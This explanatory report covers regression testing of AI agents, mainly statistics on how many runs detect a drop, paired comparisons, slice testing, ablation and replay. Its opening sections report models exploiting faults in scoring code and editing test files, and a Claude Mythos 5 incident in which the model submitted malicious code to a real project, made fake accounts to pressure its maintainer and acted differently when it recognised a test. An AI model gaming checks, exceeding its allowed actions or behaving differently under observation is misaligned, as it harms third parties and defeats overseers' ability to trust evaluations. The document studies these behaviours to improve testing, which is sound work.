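Asking an agent about its rules, with questions such as "May you issue a refund before verifying the customer?", tests whether it knows them, not whether it will follow them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited faults in scoring code, although they showed that they knew users would not want this and rejected cheating when asked about it.

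Examining the agent's run works better than adding hidden tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents easy opportunities to cheat, such as editing the test files. A model judge that examined the runs was highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating, while extra tests that the agents could not see added very little. The tasks were all programming problems, so the result may not carry over fully to customer service.

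### Recognising a test

Agents may behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. The clearest recent case comes from July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

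UK AISI later replayed the situation with several models (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test.

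If a new model passes more tests than the old one but also recognises more of them as tests, part of the gain may disappear with real customers. The operator can't easily measure how much, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it and providers don't return the raw reasoning.

Believing that a situation is artificial can also make an agent behave worse. When AISI told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model's attack rate did not fall. The Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* explains that the model justified continuing by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. A refund test with an obviously invented customer could therefore make an agent look more careful or more careless than it is in practice.

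Realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test runs that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. A shop may find such tests easier to build than a government laboratory does, because a simulated refund conversation can closely copy a real one.

### Capability tests and regression tests

Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations from regression evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what an agent can do well, and should start with a low pass rate so that the team has something to improve. A regression evaluation checks that the agent still handles what it used to, and its pass rate should stay close to 100%. Once an agent passes a capability task consistently, the team can move the task into the regression suite.

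Combining capability and regression tasks in one score makes the result hard to interpret. If the shop's agent learns to handle exchanges but starts skipping some identity checks, the combined score may stay the same. With separate suites, the operator would see the capability score rise and the regression score fall.

However, moving tasks across after only a few passes creates false alarms. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing five attempts in a row (0.9⁵). The shop might then add the task to a suite that should always pass, where it will fail one run in ten on average even if nothing has changed.

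A regression suite also needs cases where the agent should not take the action being tested. Anthropic's tests for web search in its Claude app included some questions that required a search and others that the model should answer from memory. With only the first kind, a model that searched for everything would have scored well. The refund shop's tests should likewise include a customer who only wants to know the delivery charge, because an agent that demands proof of identity from everyone would pass every refund test.

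### How much of the intent can an operator write down?

The optimistic view is that operators could write down most of what they want but haven't specified. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a run. If two of the shop's managers disagree about whether the agent may refund a gift to the person who received it, the policy is unclear, and they have to settle it to write the test.

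Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for this view. In one of their airline tasks, a coding agent had to write a test without seeing the baggage policy. It searched the database, found no basic-economy booking with a checked bag, and concluded that the free allowance was zero. Its test rejected a correct booking with one free bag. When the same agent was given a library of written rules, it found a rule that linked the allowance to membership status, and its new test accepted the booking.

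Across 58 τ²-bench tasks, the tests that the full system generated agreed with the official verdicts with a kappa of 0.79. Without the rule library, kappa fell to 0.47. The comparison favours the library somewhat, because its airline rules came from other tasks in the same benchmark.

The same experiment shows that writing down too much can make a test worse. The system also had nine short principles for writing tests, such as checking outcomes and ignoring details that the task leaves open. When it had the rule library but not these principles, it wrote more checks and rejected more correct runs, and kappa fell to 0.25, well below the 0.56 of a coding agent that had neither.

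Cao and colleagues are less optimistic about how much an operator can specify, because some expert norms are hard to write as formal rules. Their method therefore cannot detect when an agent breaks those norms. Unwanted side effects are another difficulty, because an operator cannot list everything an agent should leave alone. Comparing the database with its expected state avoids the need for a list, since any unexpected change fails the run. But Cao and colleagues found cases in τ-bench where this comparison rejected a legitimate alternative that another of the benchmark's checks accepted.

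Rules can also miss harmful changes in behaviour when the agent isn't trying to cheat. *CRAB-Bench* (2026), which tests travel-booking agents, checks that the prices an agent quotes before payment match the actual charges, but the check runs only if the agent mentions a price. If a prompt edit asking for shorter replies led the agent to stop quoting prices, the check would never run, even though customers would be worse informed.

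A shop that runs a refund agent can specify the rules that matter most and test them in code. These rules cover who may receive a refund, how much, on which card and after which check. It is harder to specify how the agent should behave when a customer is grieving, or when following the policy would plainly be unfair. Before OpenAI released the overly agreeable GPT-4o update, some testers could say only that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. A test for flattery is easy to write once somebody has identified flattery as the problem, but nobody had written one before the release.

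## How many test runs does it take to detect a regression?

Even when a grader judges every run correctly, scores can vary by chance. If the refund shop's suite scores 90% before a prompt edit and 88% after it, the edit may have made the agent worse, or the difference may be due to chance. Jarmak describes a comparison of two coding-agent configurations on five tasks. One configuration scored 0.054 higher overall, with a lead of 0.300 on a single task. After three fresh runs of each, the overall lead was 0.0035 and the lead on that task had disappeared.

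Averaging several runs of each version reduces the effect of chance on the score. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how much the score varies between runs of the same version and how small a drop the operator wants to detect.

### The sample-size formula

Bjarnason and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of times to run the whole suite on each version:

n = 2(z₁₋α/2 + z₁₋β)² σ² / δ²

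- δ is the smallest change in the score that the operator wants to detect.
- σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs of the same version.
- α is the significance level, the chance of reporting a difference when the two versions are equally good.
- 1 − β is the power, the chance of detecting a real change of size δ.
- The z terms convert these chances into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For 5% significance and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84.

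The average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A test at the 5% level detects a difference when the averages are at least 1.96 standard errors apart. If the true change, δ, were exactly that large, the measured change would reach the threshold only about half the time. To detect the change 80% of the time, δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. This means δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

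The table shows the runs needed per version at 5% significance and 80% power. The three values of σ are the lowest, median and highest from the 60,000-run experiment on 500 software-repair tasks.

| Change to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Detecting a change half as large takes four times as many runs. The smallest entries are too low, because the formula assumes σ is known, and σ can't be estimated from a single run of each version. Jarmak cites a recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs to estimate σ.

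With too few runs, the losses a test detects also tend to look larger than they are. If σ is 1.5 points and each version is run once, the scores must differ by about 4.2 points to count as significant. A real 2-point loss would produce a gap that large only about 15% of the time, and the measured loss would then be at least twice the real one.

A smaller suite needs more runs, so the total number of attempts stays about the same. With 50 similar tasks instead of 500, σ would be about 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point change would take 89 runs instead of nine, which is about 4,500 attempts per version in both cases.

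### What the runs cost

On 500 tasks, the 36 runs needed to detect a 1-point change amount to 18,000 attempts per version. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 attempts, or about 426,000 per attempt. At that rate, 18,000 attempts would use 7.7 billion tokens and cost about $7,700 per version for every $1 in the average price per million tokens. Many of these tokens are earlier conversation resent to the model, which providers often charge for at a lower rate.

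The cost per attempt varies widely between agents. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which proposes a framework for testing agents, assumes that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. At that price, 18,000 attempts would cost $90,000 to $270,000. But the paper's own experiments, on simpler scenarios, cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about three cents each, which would bring the cost of 18,000 attempts to about $540.

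Time can be as much of an obstacle as money. Bjarnason and colleagues needed about 3,500 hours on Nvidia A100 chips for the 40,000 attempts by the two models they hosted themselves. At that speed, 18,000 attempts would keep an eight-chip server busy for about eight days. One server would therefore be too slow for an operator who had to test a release every day, as the makers of Claude Code would.

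### Pass rates and rare failures

If attempts are independent of one another, an operator can calculate the number of attempts directly from the pass rates. One attempt by an agent with pass rate p has a variance of p(1 − p). To detect a change from p₁ to p₂, each version needs:

n = (z₁₋α/2 + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Change | Attempts per version |
|---|---|
| Pass rate falls from 50% to 47% | about 4,350 |
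| Pass rate falls from 98% to 95% | about 585 |
| Violation rate rises from 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |

Detecting the same three-point loss takes more than seven times as many attempts from 50% as from 98%, because a score near 100% varies less by chance. This is another reason to keep regression tasks separate from capability tasks. An operator who cares only about losses can use a one-sided test, which replaces 1.96 with 1.64 and needs about a fifth fewer attempts.

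Rare violations still take many test runs to measure. If a change raised the share of refunds issued without an identity check from 1% to 2%, 100 runs of each version would contain about one skipped check before the change and two after it. The version before the change could easily show more skipped checks by chance.

A test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is roughly 3/n. So 300 clean runs rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but a shop with a thousand refunds a day could still be sending out nearly ten unverified ones daily. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

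The usual error bars understate this uncertainty. They extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, but after 50 passes out of 50, the usual estimate of the standard error is zero, as if the agent could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position* that such methods usually make error bars far too narrow on small benchmarks.

Bhardwaj uses an interval that works better in small samples, and adds "inconclusive" to the usual verdicts of pass and fail. Suppose an operator requires a pass rate of at least 85%, and the agent passes 90% of its test runs. After 50 or 100 runs, the interval still extends below 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive, and a team that allows only "pass" and "fail" would have to guess. After 200 runs, the verdict is a pass.

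### Comparing versions on the same tasks

An operator can reduce noise without extra runs by giving both versions the same tasks. If each version faced a different random selection, one might score higher because it got the easier tasks. When the tasks are the same, the operator can compare the results task by task. For scores A and B on one task:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

When both versions run on the same tasks, the covariance between their scores is usually positive because they tend to fail on the same hard tasks. The difference between their scores therefore varies less than it would if each version ran on a separate selection of tasks. For this reason, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons wherever possible.

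Suppose the old version passes 250 of 500 tasks and the new one passes 235. The new version fails 40 tasks that the old one passed (negative flips) and passes 25 that the old one failed. McNemar's test, which Jarmak recommends for paired pass-or-fail results, uses only these 65 tasks:

z = (40 − 25) / √(40 + 25) = 1.86

The p-value here is about 0.06, but an analysis that ignored the pairing would give about 0.34. When outcomes differ on 13% of tasks, as they do here, a paired test needs about 1,130 tasks to detect a three-point fall, while an unpaired test needs about 4,350 per version. That level of disagreement is realistic, since two runs of the same Qwen Code release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks.

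Pairing works only if both versions run exactly the same task. In one of Jarmak's designs, one configuration received a modified copy of the code and the other received the original, so the comparison was no longer paired even though the tasks had the same names.

Averaging several attempts at each task helps further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates prediction noise, which arises when a model gives different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that scores 50% has to beat another by about 11 points for the gap to be significant in an unpaired test. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's measurements come from tests of correctness, so the gains may differ for tests of policy compliance.

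### Why repeated attempts are not new evidence about other tasks

Averaging repeated attempts at each question reduces only prediction noise, which is the variation in a model's answers to the same question. In an example by Miller, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, making two attempts per question instead of one lowers the variance of the score by a third, and making four lowers it by half. More attempts can never lower it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

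An operator who treats repeated attempts as independent will therefore overestimate the precision of the result. Suppose the shop runs ten tasks 100 times each and the agent passes half of the 1,000 attempts. The standard error would be 1.6 points if the attempts were independent, but it is about 9.2 points if the tasks vary in difficulty as in Miller's example, because the shop has sampled only ten kinds of request.

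Which figure matters depends on whether the shop cares only about those ten tasks. If it does, data noise is irrelevant and repeating them is enough. If they stand in for thousands of different customer requests, the shop needs more tasks. The σ in the table of required runs comes from repeating one fixed set of 500 tasks, so 36 runs can show that the agent got worse on those tasks, but not that it got worse at software repair in general.

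Similar tasks cause a milder version of the same problem. Miller reanalysed DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for related questions. A shop would also learn less from twenty rewordings of a complaint about a broken kettle than from twenty different complaints.

### Testing slices

An average over many tasks can hide a serious loss on a few of them. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argue that operators should test slices of related cases and treat a slice as failing when its score drops by more than a set threshold.

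One study had five GPT-3.5 models classify online comments as toxic or harmless, using four prompts, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Across these updates, 10.9% of predictions changed from right to wrong. A 500-case test suite that raised an alarm for every such change would produce about 55 alarms. But overall accuracy is too coarse to reveal these regressions. In 87.9% of the comparisons where it improved, at least one correct prediction became wrong.

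The losses were also concentrated in toxic discussions. These made up only 42.5% of a set of discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but accounted for 90% of the regressions, possibly because some newer models answered "non-toxic" more readily. Ma and colleagues also found that regressions were more common in discussions about politics or code, but this breakdown is less certain because the set contained only 74 toxic discussions.

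Random variation explains only some of these regressions. For 63.8% of the regressions, Ma and colleagues found no uncertainty in the model's answer when they sampled it 20 times. The models are obsolete and the task involved no tools, so the percentages don't carry over to current agents. The reasoning still applies, because a shop's agent can fail every refund request from a gift recipient with little effect on its average success rate.

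Testing each slice separately takes many more attempts. If the shop divides 500 tasks into 20 equal slices, each contains only 25. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 98% to 95% in one slice takes 585 attempts per version, or 11,700 per version for all 20.

More tests also mean more false alarms. If nothing has changed and the shop tests 20 independent slices at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each slice is tested at the 0.25% level. This brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5% but nearly doubles the attempts needed, to about 1,110 per slice and more than 22,000 in total.

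Bhardwaj uses a less strict version, the Holm–Bonferroni method. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. This still limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%, but makes it easier to detect several real regressions at once.

The shop could also rerun only the slices that raise an alarm. With 20 unchanged slices, an average of one would need a rerun, and the chance that any slice failed both tests would be about 5%. But the shop would miss more regressions, because if each test detects a regression 80% of the time, both tests would catch it only 64% of the time. The shop might accept that lower detection rate for the tone of its replies but not for identity checks.

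### Noise that more runs do not remove

All these calculations assume that the two versions differ only in the change under test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) shows that differences in the computers that run a test can easily break this assumption. Engineers ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six memory and processing power settings. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit (p < 0.01).

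Under the strictest limit, the system shut down a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks, compared with 0.5% with no limit. Tripling the allowance cut errors to 2.1% but made no significant difference to the score, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway.

Beyond that point, extra resources made the test easier. Success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the agent could now install large software packages or run tests that needed a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models first installed a full set of data-science tools, which used up the memory under a tight limit. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory. A change of model could therefore look like a regression under one limit but not under another.

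The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic tested 227 problems ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they did not measure this. Anthropic advises being sceptical of differences under 3 points between published scores unless the test conditions match.

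More runs don't help if the conditions differ systematically between versions. If the shop tests its old prompt on one server and its new prompt on a slower one, all 36 runs of the new prompt share the same disadvantage, and averaging them gives a more precise estimate that is still biased. The shop can avoid this by alternating between versions on the same machines over the same period. This means it can't save money by reusing stored results from the old version.

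### Combinations of prompts, tools and models

The number of attempts needed multiplies when several parts of an agent can vary. Three versions of a prompt, two sets of tool descriptions and four models form 24 combinations. At 585 attempts per combination, testing them all takes about 14,000 attempts. Testing 20 slices of each combination to the same standard takes about 281,000.

Measuring the interaction between two edits is harder still, because it requires four versions of the agent instead of two and the estimate combines the noise from all four. Detecting an interaction of a given size therefore takes about four times as many total attempts as detecting a difference of that size between two versions.

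Jarmak suggests that changing one component at a time is usually enough to find the first claim that the evidence doesn't support. But this can miss losses that appear only when changes are combined, like the one Anthropic linked to the length limits in Claude Code's prompt. If the budget allows only one thorough comparison, the shop should compare the exact version it plans to release with the one customers are using, and test the individual changes only if the new version does worse.

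### Stopping a test early

An operator can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear, but repeating an ordinary significance test is not a valid way to decide when to stop. Checking at the 5% level after each of five equal batches raises the chance of a false alarm to about 14%, because random variation can produce a false alarm at every check.

Sequential tests allow for this. Bhardwaj applies one that the statistician Abraham Wald developed, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses, for example that the agent passes 90% of runs or only 80%. After each run, the operator updates a running total:

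- A pass adds log(0.80/0.90), or −0.118.
- A failure adds log(0.20/0.10), or +0.693.

The operator accepts the agent if the total falls to −2.25, rejects it if the total reaches +2.89, and otherwise continues testing. These limits keep the chance of rejecting a good agent to about 5% and the chance of accepting a bad one to about 10%. An agent that never fails is accepted after 20 runs, and one that always fails is rejected after five.

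In Bhardwaj's worked example, this test takes an average of 52 runs for a good agent and 34 for a bad one, but the formulas in the same paper give about 54 for both. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 101 runs, so this test reduces the number by nearly half. In experiments, Bhardwaj reports a 78% reduction, which is plausible for agents whose pass rates are far from the threshold.

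The test saves fewer runs when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. At about 85%, it takes 80 runs on average, and an individual test can take far more than 101. Rare failures also still take many runs to detect. Distinguishing a 1% violation rate from a 2% one takes over 600 runs on average, compared with almost 1,200 for a test with a fixed number of runs.

This test compares one version with a fixed standard, so it needs fewer runs than comparing two versions whose rates are both uncertain. It assumes that attempts are independent. If the shop always starts with its easiest tasks, a faulty agent could pass before it reaches a hard one, so the shop should draw tasks at random.

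Operators might also learn more from each run than whether it passed. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) apply statistical tests to the whole sequence of an agent's actions, and report that these tests are far more sensitive than pass@1 in diagnosing inconsistency. Such a test could detect a change in the refund agent's actions before any refund goes wrong. However, like a grader that requires steps in an exact order, it would also flag harmless changes in that order.

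## How do teams test for regressions, and how well do the methods work?

Most open-source agent projects have tests, but few cover the parts that a prompt edit affects. Hasan and colleagues examined unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately, in 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. About 1% of the tests involved a prompt, and under 5% covered the part of the agent where the model plans its actions. More than 70% of the testing effort went into tools and workflows.

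This is partly sensible. The code inside process_refund gives the same result every time, so a test of it is cheap and a failure indicates a real problem. A test that calls a model costs money and can fail by chance. Developers mostly dealt with this by adapting familiar techniques, such as checking that an answer contains an expected item instead of requiring an exact match.

The 1% figure may understate how much attention prompts get, because a project can keep its prompt evaluations outside its unit tests. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 popular open-source agents and found conventional tests in 87.3% of them. They found evaluation, benchmark or red-team material, which tests the whole agent, in 49.7%. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, has evaluations that check whether the agent picks the expected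 sequence of tools.

A project with only a benchmark script counts towards the 49.7%, so the share that reruns evaluations after every prompt edit is probably lower. Dai and colleagues recorded what the repositories contained, which doesn't show whether a control works. Repositories also leave out hosted services and operators' deployment settings. Companies with closed-source agents may have large private test suites, as Anthropic does.

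### What companies report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in use or in pilot projects and surveyed other practitioners. Fifteen of the teams had no set of test tasks with expected results and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built a test set, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

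In the survey, 74% of respondents with deployed agents had people check the outputs, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered this question, so from sampling error alone, the true figure for human checks could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues also recruited respondents partly through their own professional networks. They collected the data between April and November 2025, so practice may have changed since.

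One reason the teams didn't build test sets was the time involved, as two spent months collecting and labelling data. Another was that feedback could be slow to arrive. A coding agent's work can at least be compiled and run, but one team's insurance agent got feedback only through later events, such as financial losses or delays to patients' approvals.

Human review suits agents that stop often, and 68% of the deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. But it is a weak way to detect regressions. A reviewer who approves refunds one at a time will catch some bad ones, but is unlikely to notice that skipped identity checks have risen from 1% to 2% unless somebody keeps count.

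### Suites built from past failures

The simplest automated method is a fixed test suite built from past failures. When a refund goes wrong, the shop saves the customer's request and the state of the database, writes a grader for the correct outcome, and reruns the case after every change. Pan and colleagues found teams in several fields working this way. They started with a small set of questions and agreed answers, then added real interactions that experts had reviewed.

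Such a suite catches the return of known faults, and its failures are easy to interpret because somebody has already investigated each case. But it contains only cases that the agent once got wrong, so it can miss a regression in something that has always worked. If the agent has never refunded the wrong card, for example, no complaint has led anybody to write a test for it. The shop therefore also needs to include ordinary successful requests from its logs.

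Mutation testing can show whether a suite would detect a fault. Bhardwaj proposes a version for agents in which the tester deliberately alters the prompt, tools, model or context and counts how many altered versions the suite detects. The shop could delete the identity rule and see whether any test fails. If the agent stops checking identities and every test still passes, the suite has a serious gap. A deleted rule is easier to detect than a slightly weakened one, so detecting the deletion doesn't prove that the suite would detect subtler changes.

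### Removing lines one at a time

Ablation helps find which line of a prompt causes a behaviour. An engineer runs the test suite with and without one line, then restores it and repeats the process with the next. Anthropic discovered the harm from Claude Code's length limits this way after its earlier tests had missed it. Nobody seems to have measured how many regressions ablation finds in general, so that case is the best evidence for it.

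Ablating a 40-line prompt by removing one line at a time requires testing 41 versions, including the original. With 585 attempts per version, enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 98% to 95%, the total is about 24,000. Even if none of the lines mattered, testing all 40 at the 5% significance level would produce two false alarms on average.

An engineer who knows that the prompt is causing a fault can search faster by removing half the lines, checking whether the fault disappears, and halving again. Six rounds are enough for 40 lines. This works if a single line causes the fault and the agent can still do its job without the other lines. It can fail if two lines cause the fault together and end up in different halves.

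Removing a newly added line only repeats the comparison of the old and new prompts. Keeping the new line and removing its neighbours one at a time is more informative, because it can show which older instruction the new line conflicts with.

### Testing several wordings

Teams use a paraphrase set to test whether a result depends on an instruction's wording. They write several versions of the instruction with the same meaning, run the test suite on each, and compare the spread in results between wordings with the spread expected by chance.

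Suppose five wordings get 200 runs each, and the shares of refunds with an identity check are 98%, 97%, 98%, 97% and 91%. If the true rate were 97% for all of them, the standard deviation from chance would be:

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 200) = 1.2 percentage points

The fifth wording's result is about five standard deviations below that rate, so chance is a poor explanation. The shop should look for something that this wording implies and the others don't, because a later edit could introduce the same implication.

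Testing with paraphrases fails if the paraphrases differ in meaning. It can also overstate how good the top-scoring wording is, since that wording probably owes part of its lead to luck. A team should therefore test it again before quoting its score. There is no published measure of how often paraphrase sets catch regressions in agents.

Teams can reword customers' messages in the same way. Bhardwaj includes this among the metamorphic tests, which check that related inputs lead to suitably related results. For example, a formal complaint about a broken kettle and a hurried one should produce the same refund. Teams don't need to know the correct refund to run this test, but an agent that makes the same mistake both times will pass.

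### Contract checks

A contract check is a rule in code that every run must satisfy, such as "a refund never exceeds the price paid". Chishti and colleagues propose grouping these rules by type of risk, giving each group its own threshold, and holding back an update for review if any group falls short. In their coding assistant example, database code must pass its tests more than 95% of the time, JSON output must always have the right format, and no security violations are allowed.

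Contract checks catch problems like the format failures that Chishti and colleagues saw across Claude models. Many need no reference answer, so the shop can also run them on live conversations.

Setting the thresholds is harder. Chishti and colleagues chose theirs by intuition and list calibration as an open problem. If an agent's output is valid 99.5% of the time, 39% of 100-run tests will contain at least one invalid output, so a gate that requires 100% validity would often block an update that is no worse than the current version. If code can detect an invalid output and ask the model to try again, the shop can accept a lower threshold.

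Contracts also check only the conditions someone thought to write down. For example, a call to process_refund with a valid order number and the right price passes even if the customer owns two kettles and the agent refunded the wrong one.

### Choosing tests by what changed

Running a full suite after every edit may cost too much. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, propose running a small sample first and using it to predict where the change did damage:

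1. Run the whole suite on the old version and calculate ten measures of behaviour from the logs, such as the share of steps that the agent spent testing its work.
2. Group the tasks into slices of 5 to 19, so that the tasks in a slice have similar measures and mostly the same result.
3. After a change, run between one and four tasks from each slice on the new version.
4. Predict which slices got worse, and examine those first. The prediction comes from a classifier trained on earlier changes.

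They tested this on mini-swe-agent, a simple coding agent, with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and four real changes.

| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices with more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: new submission instructions | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Prompt: tool calls replace commands typed as text | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |
| Model: Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
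| Model: Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |

The first edit mainly renamed the command for submitting a finished fix, and added an instruction to use it only after completing all the work and a warning that the agent could not continue afterwards. None of this concerned how to repair a bug, but the agent solved 29 fewer tasks. The second edit raised the score by nearly 25 points, but a fifth of the slices got worse.

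Muse and colleagues scored each ordering of the slices by how quickly it reached the worsened ones. CASPER's ordering scored 8% to 49% higher than a random one, and usually did better with more sampled tasks. These percentages are hard to interpret because a random order should score about 0.5 over the whole list, but the paper's random baseline scores between 0.40 and 0.45. The curves may stop before the end of the list. If they don't, CASPER's lowest scores, 0.47 and 0.48, are no better than chance. The classifier also missed between 12% and 34% of the worsened slices.

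Some of those slices may not have got worse. Muse and colleagues counted even one extra failure as a regression. If each task that passed once has a 5% chance of failing when repeated, a slice of ten such tasks will appear to get worse 40% of the time with no change to the agent. Grouping tasks by their result in one run makes these false regressions more likely, because some of the tasks passed by luck.

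The potential saving is still attractive, since four tasks from each of 52 slices come to 208 runs instead of 500. But the refund shop would have to devise its own measures, because CASPER's are specific to programming. One, for example, compares the files the agent edited with those in a known correct fix. The shop would also need a history of earlier changes to train the classifier. And it should run its identity tests every time, whatever the ranking, because a missed regression there would cost much more than the runs.

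### Replaying a recorded run

An agent's failure is hard to reproduce because a second run may take a different route. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records the input and output each time the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses a route through its workflow. A developer can then replay the run with some components returning their recorded outputs while others run live with new code.

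In one of their six test incidents, the agent used the order number as the refund amount. To test a repair, the replay passes the recorded request to the new version of the refund tool. The test succeeds if the tool rejects the request.

In all six incidents, the test failed on the faulty tool and passed on both the repaired tool and a harmless edit. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and checks together, so this shows only that the mechanism works. They also introduced 192 small faults into the repaired tools, one at a time:

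- The replay tests caught 51 of them.
- Another 110 could not have affected the result with these recordings. For example, some were in code that the recorded input never reached.
- The other 31 changed only details that the checks deliberately ignored, and the tool still blocked the unsafe action.

The tests caught 51 of the 82 faults that changed behaviour, or 62%. A comparison test that replayed every component, including the tool, caught none, because the new code never ran. The 110 faults show how little one recording covers. For example, if the recorded refund was for $48,000, the test gives the same result for a limit of $500 as for a limit of $5,000.

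Replay becomes difficult once the new run departs from the recording. Chronicle returns recorded outputs by name and position, so a tool's second call gets the second recorded result. If the new run calls a replayed component more or fewer times than the old one, the replay stops with an error and the developer needs a new recording. Chronicle doesn't detect a change in the order of calls if their number stays the same. For example, if the recorded run looked up the kettle and then the toaster, an agent that looks up the toaster first would receive the kettle's details.

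After a prompt edit, the agent is likely to depart from the recording, because the model has to run live from the first step. It may soon call a tool for which the recording has no result. From then on, the shop needs a test database and a simulated customer, as it would for an ordinary test run. Chawla and Koul tested replay with simulated models that gave fixed outputs, so their results don't show how well it works with a real model.

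Recordings can still help with a prompt edit if the shop tests one step at a time. It can take a recorded conversation up to the moment before the identity check, swap in the new prompt, and have the model generate the next response 50 times. Each repetition takes one model call instead of a whole run. The test shows how the edit affects that decision, but it misses later effects, and the new prompt might never have led to that point in the conversation.

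### Getting more out of each run

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay combines several ways to reduce the number of runs a test needs. Early stopping let each test end after 22 runs instead of 100, a 78% reduction, but this was an easy case because all the agents passed every run. The runs were also short. In related experiments with the same scenarios, runs averaged 106 to 561 tokens depending on the model, while the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested used hundreds of thousands.

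AgentAssay can also reduce each run to a "fingerprint", a list of numbers describing features such as tool use and the structure of the steps. A statistical test then checks whether the average fingerprint has shifted. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this test had 86% power to detect changes in behaviour, compared with 0% for pass-or-fail testing.

The comparison is less impressive than it looks because pass rates stayed at 100% throughout, so a pass-or-fail test had no drop in success to detect. The 86% figure shows that fingerprints are sensitive to changes in behaviour, but those changes may be harmless or even intended. For example, if the shop made an edit asking for shorter replies and it worked, the fingerprint would shift. When a fingerprint shifts, reading some transcripts makes more sense than automatically blocking the release.

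The reported saving for the complete system is 100% because it analyses recorded runs instead of making new ones. This is useful for checking past conversations against a new contract. But recordings of the old version can't show how the agent responds to a new prompt, and Bhardwaj states in the cost analysis that regression tests still need live runs.

Two other savings depend on assumptions that a prompt edit can break:

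- The test can start from the results of an earlier version, which reduces the number of new runs. Its error rates hold only if the two versions have similar pass rates, and that is what the test is supposed to find out.
- A cheaper model can stand in for the real one in some runs. By Bhardwaj's formula, this cuts the cost to about 27% if the two models' behaviour has a correlation of 0.9. But an edit can affect two models differently, as the abstention instructions did with GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

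### Fixed versions and gradual release

Tests miss some regressions, so operators also limit how much can change at once and how many people a change reaches. They can request a fixed model version and give each prompt a version number. Numbering the whole configuration, including the tool descriptions, scaffold and settings, and storing that number with every conversation helps operators trace what a faulty version did. For example, a shop whose agent issues refunds could list every refund that version issued.

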